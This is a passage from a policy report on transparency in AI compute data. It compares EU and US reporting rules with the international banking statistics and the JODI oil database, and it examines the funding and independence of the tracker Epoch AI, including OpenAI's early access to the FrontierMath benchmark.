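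The European Commission describes the EU's database as a way to achieve greater transparency, but The Journal reports that the public sees only totals for each member state. Residents therefore can't compare two data centres in their town, although the Commission can. Members of the European Parliament objected to the secrecy clause in a letter that Euronews (2026) quoted in May, and legal experts told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause might break the EU's own transparency rules.

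US state laws on models used inside AI companies also keep the reports confidential. A federal bill from March 2026, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would instead require companies to tell the public how they build, train and deploy their models, according to the Office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026).

It is often best to publish totals first and details later. A regulator could receive figures for each site every month, publish national totals every six months, and release the site figures after two or three years. People could then use the site figures to check whether the regulator had added up the old totals correctly.

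### How bankers and oil ministers got their data

A few years after the financial crisis of 1931, the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, recalled a feeling that officials might have slowed the growth of debt if they had known its size in time. *The central banking contribution to international statistics* quotes the passage. Regular statistics on banks' foreign business began only in the 1960s, when banks were lending large sums in foreign currencies to get around domestic rules and the central banks of ten rich countries wanted to monitor the risks.

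Commercial banks report to their own central bank, which adds up the figures and sends national totals to the Bank for International Settlements, according to its *Guide to the international financial statistics* (2003). National law can make reporting compulsory. South Africa's *Regulations relating to Banks*, for example, require banks to complete a quarterly return whose contents are closed to the public.

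Countries take part voluntarily, but they have a good reason to join, because new members get access to existing members' full data in return for their own. The number of reporting countries rose from 15 in 1977 to 48 in 2017, according to the Bank for International Settlements, and China and Russia both joined at the end of 2015. By 2003, the statistics covered more than 95% of banks' foreign business.

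The banking statistics first recorded loans by the location of the bank. When developing countries' debts grew in the early 1980s, these figures showed the increase but not how much each nation's banks stood to lose. Central banks therefore added another series, which counts foreign branches' loans with those of their head office. Compute statistics would have the same problem with Oracle's chips in Malaysia, so they would need separate totals by location, by owner and by the user's country.

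Much banking data isn't public, including individual banks' positions, although academics and the International Monetary Fund have been able to use some restricted data case by case (IMF 2011). The published totals also have gaps. When the Bank for International Settlements (2026) published its figures for March 2026 four months later, it had to reuse Singapore's data from June 2021 in one series. It also withheld the size of some revisions at countries' request. According to the Bank's list of *Reporting countries*, Russia's data stopped after 28 February 2022.

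Oil statistics relied more on persuasion. In the late 1990s, energy ministers blamed poor data for unstable oil prices and asked for a worldwide response. In April 2001, six international organisations, including the oil exporters' group OPEC and the International Energy Agency, launched what became the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI) and asked their member countries to complete a common monthly questionnaire. Within a year, more than 70 countries, accounting for 90% of the world's oil supply and demand, were taking part, according to JODI's *History*. In 2004, participants recommended making the database free to everyone. A similar database for natural gas took six years from the ministers' request to its public launch.

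Many participants joined but didn't report every month. In the second half of 2025, only 52% earned a "good" rating for sending regular data, according to JODI. The United Arab Emirates, Iran, Qatar, Oman, Libya and Angola had sent nothing all year, and China and Russia didn't earn a "good" rating in any category.

Official figures on oil stocks are often incomplete outside the rich countries, as the International Energy Forum's *IEF Global Oil Inventories* (2024) explains. China, which probably holds the most oil, doesn't report its stocks. The EIA's *China, the United States, and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories* (2026) estimates them at nearly 1.4 billion barrels, using trade, refining and private data. After 25 years of international cooperation, analysts still have to estimate China's oil stocks in much the same way as Epoch AI estimates the country's chips.

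Part of the reason may be that governments get no reward for contributing to a free database, since they can read everyone else's data without sending their own. Central banks also need the banking figures for their own work and have legal power over the banks that supply them. But oil stocks matter in wartime, so some governments might keep them secret even if they were rewarded for sharing.

Ownership of AI computing is more concentrated than in oil or banking, with five American companies holding about 71% of it. The US government could therefore collect data on most of the world's AI computing without persuading any other country to take part. It could then share detailed data with governments that collected the same figures from their own companies. China might refuse, as it does with oil stocks, but it joined the banking statistics, which shows that reciprocal access can appeal to a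 rival.

### The independence of the trackers

Until governments collect such data, the public depends heavily on Epoch AI. Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the money from donations whose amounts are listed in Epoch AI's *Our funding*. A funder with that much influence could affect the data without changing any numbers, by paying for some databases and not others. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million specifically for a public data-centre tracker.

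Epoch AI's clients include AI companies and investors such as Bridgewater. It aims to charge them at least as much as industry consultants do, and it spends any profit on its mission, mainly public research. Its client list gives no amounts and may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its income comes from AI companies.

The clearest example of the risk is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced a record score for its o3 model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on them, though Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems private for independent tests. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted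 that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* acknowledges that OpenAI's special access reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models, and promises that Epoch AI will own its future benchmarks and offer companies equal access. The FrontierMath episode shows that a client can gain an advantage that the public learns about only later. However, FrontierMath is a test, not a tracker, and the episode doesn't show that OpenAI has influenced Epoch AI's data on chips or models. Those databases are also easier to check, since anyone can download them and repeat many of the calculations.

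Other ways of funding a tracker have their own problems. SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies and so doesn't need donors, but the public can't examine the model. Microsoft can pay for its own statistics on AI use, but it also sells AI. A government agency has legal powers and a more stable budget, but politicians can change its questions, as happened when the US Census Bureau had to start asking firms about "Super Intelligence".

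If Epoch AI stopped publishing, the AI Index and other publications that rely on its figures would soon be out of date. People could keep copies of the old data, but a new team updating it would make some judgements differently, so the numbers might jump even if nothing had changed in the world.

A second team could reduce this risk by independently assessing a sample of models and data centres every year. Differences between its results and Epoch AI's would show how much depends on Epoch AI's judgement, and the second team would already know the method if it had to take over. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle for a government, since the grant for the data-centre tracker was $2.74 million, about what Megaspeed, the cloud company at the centre of the smuggling dispute, paid for 80 chips.
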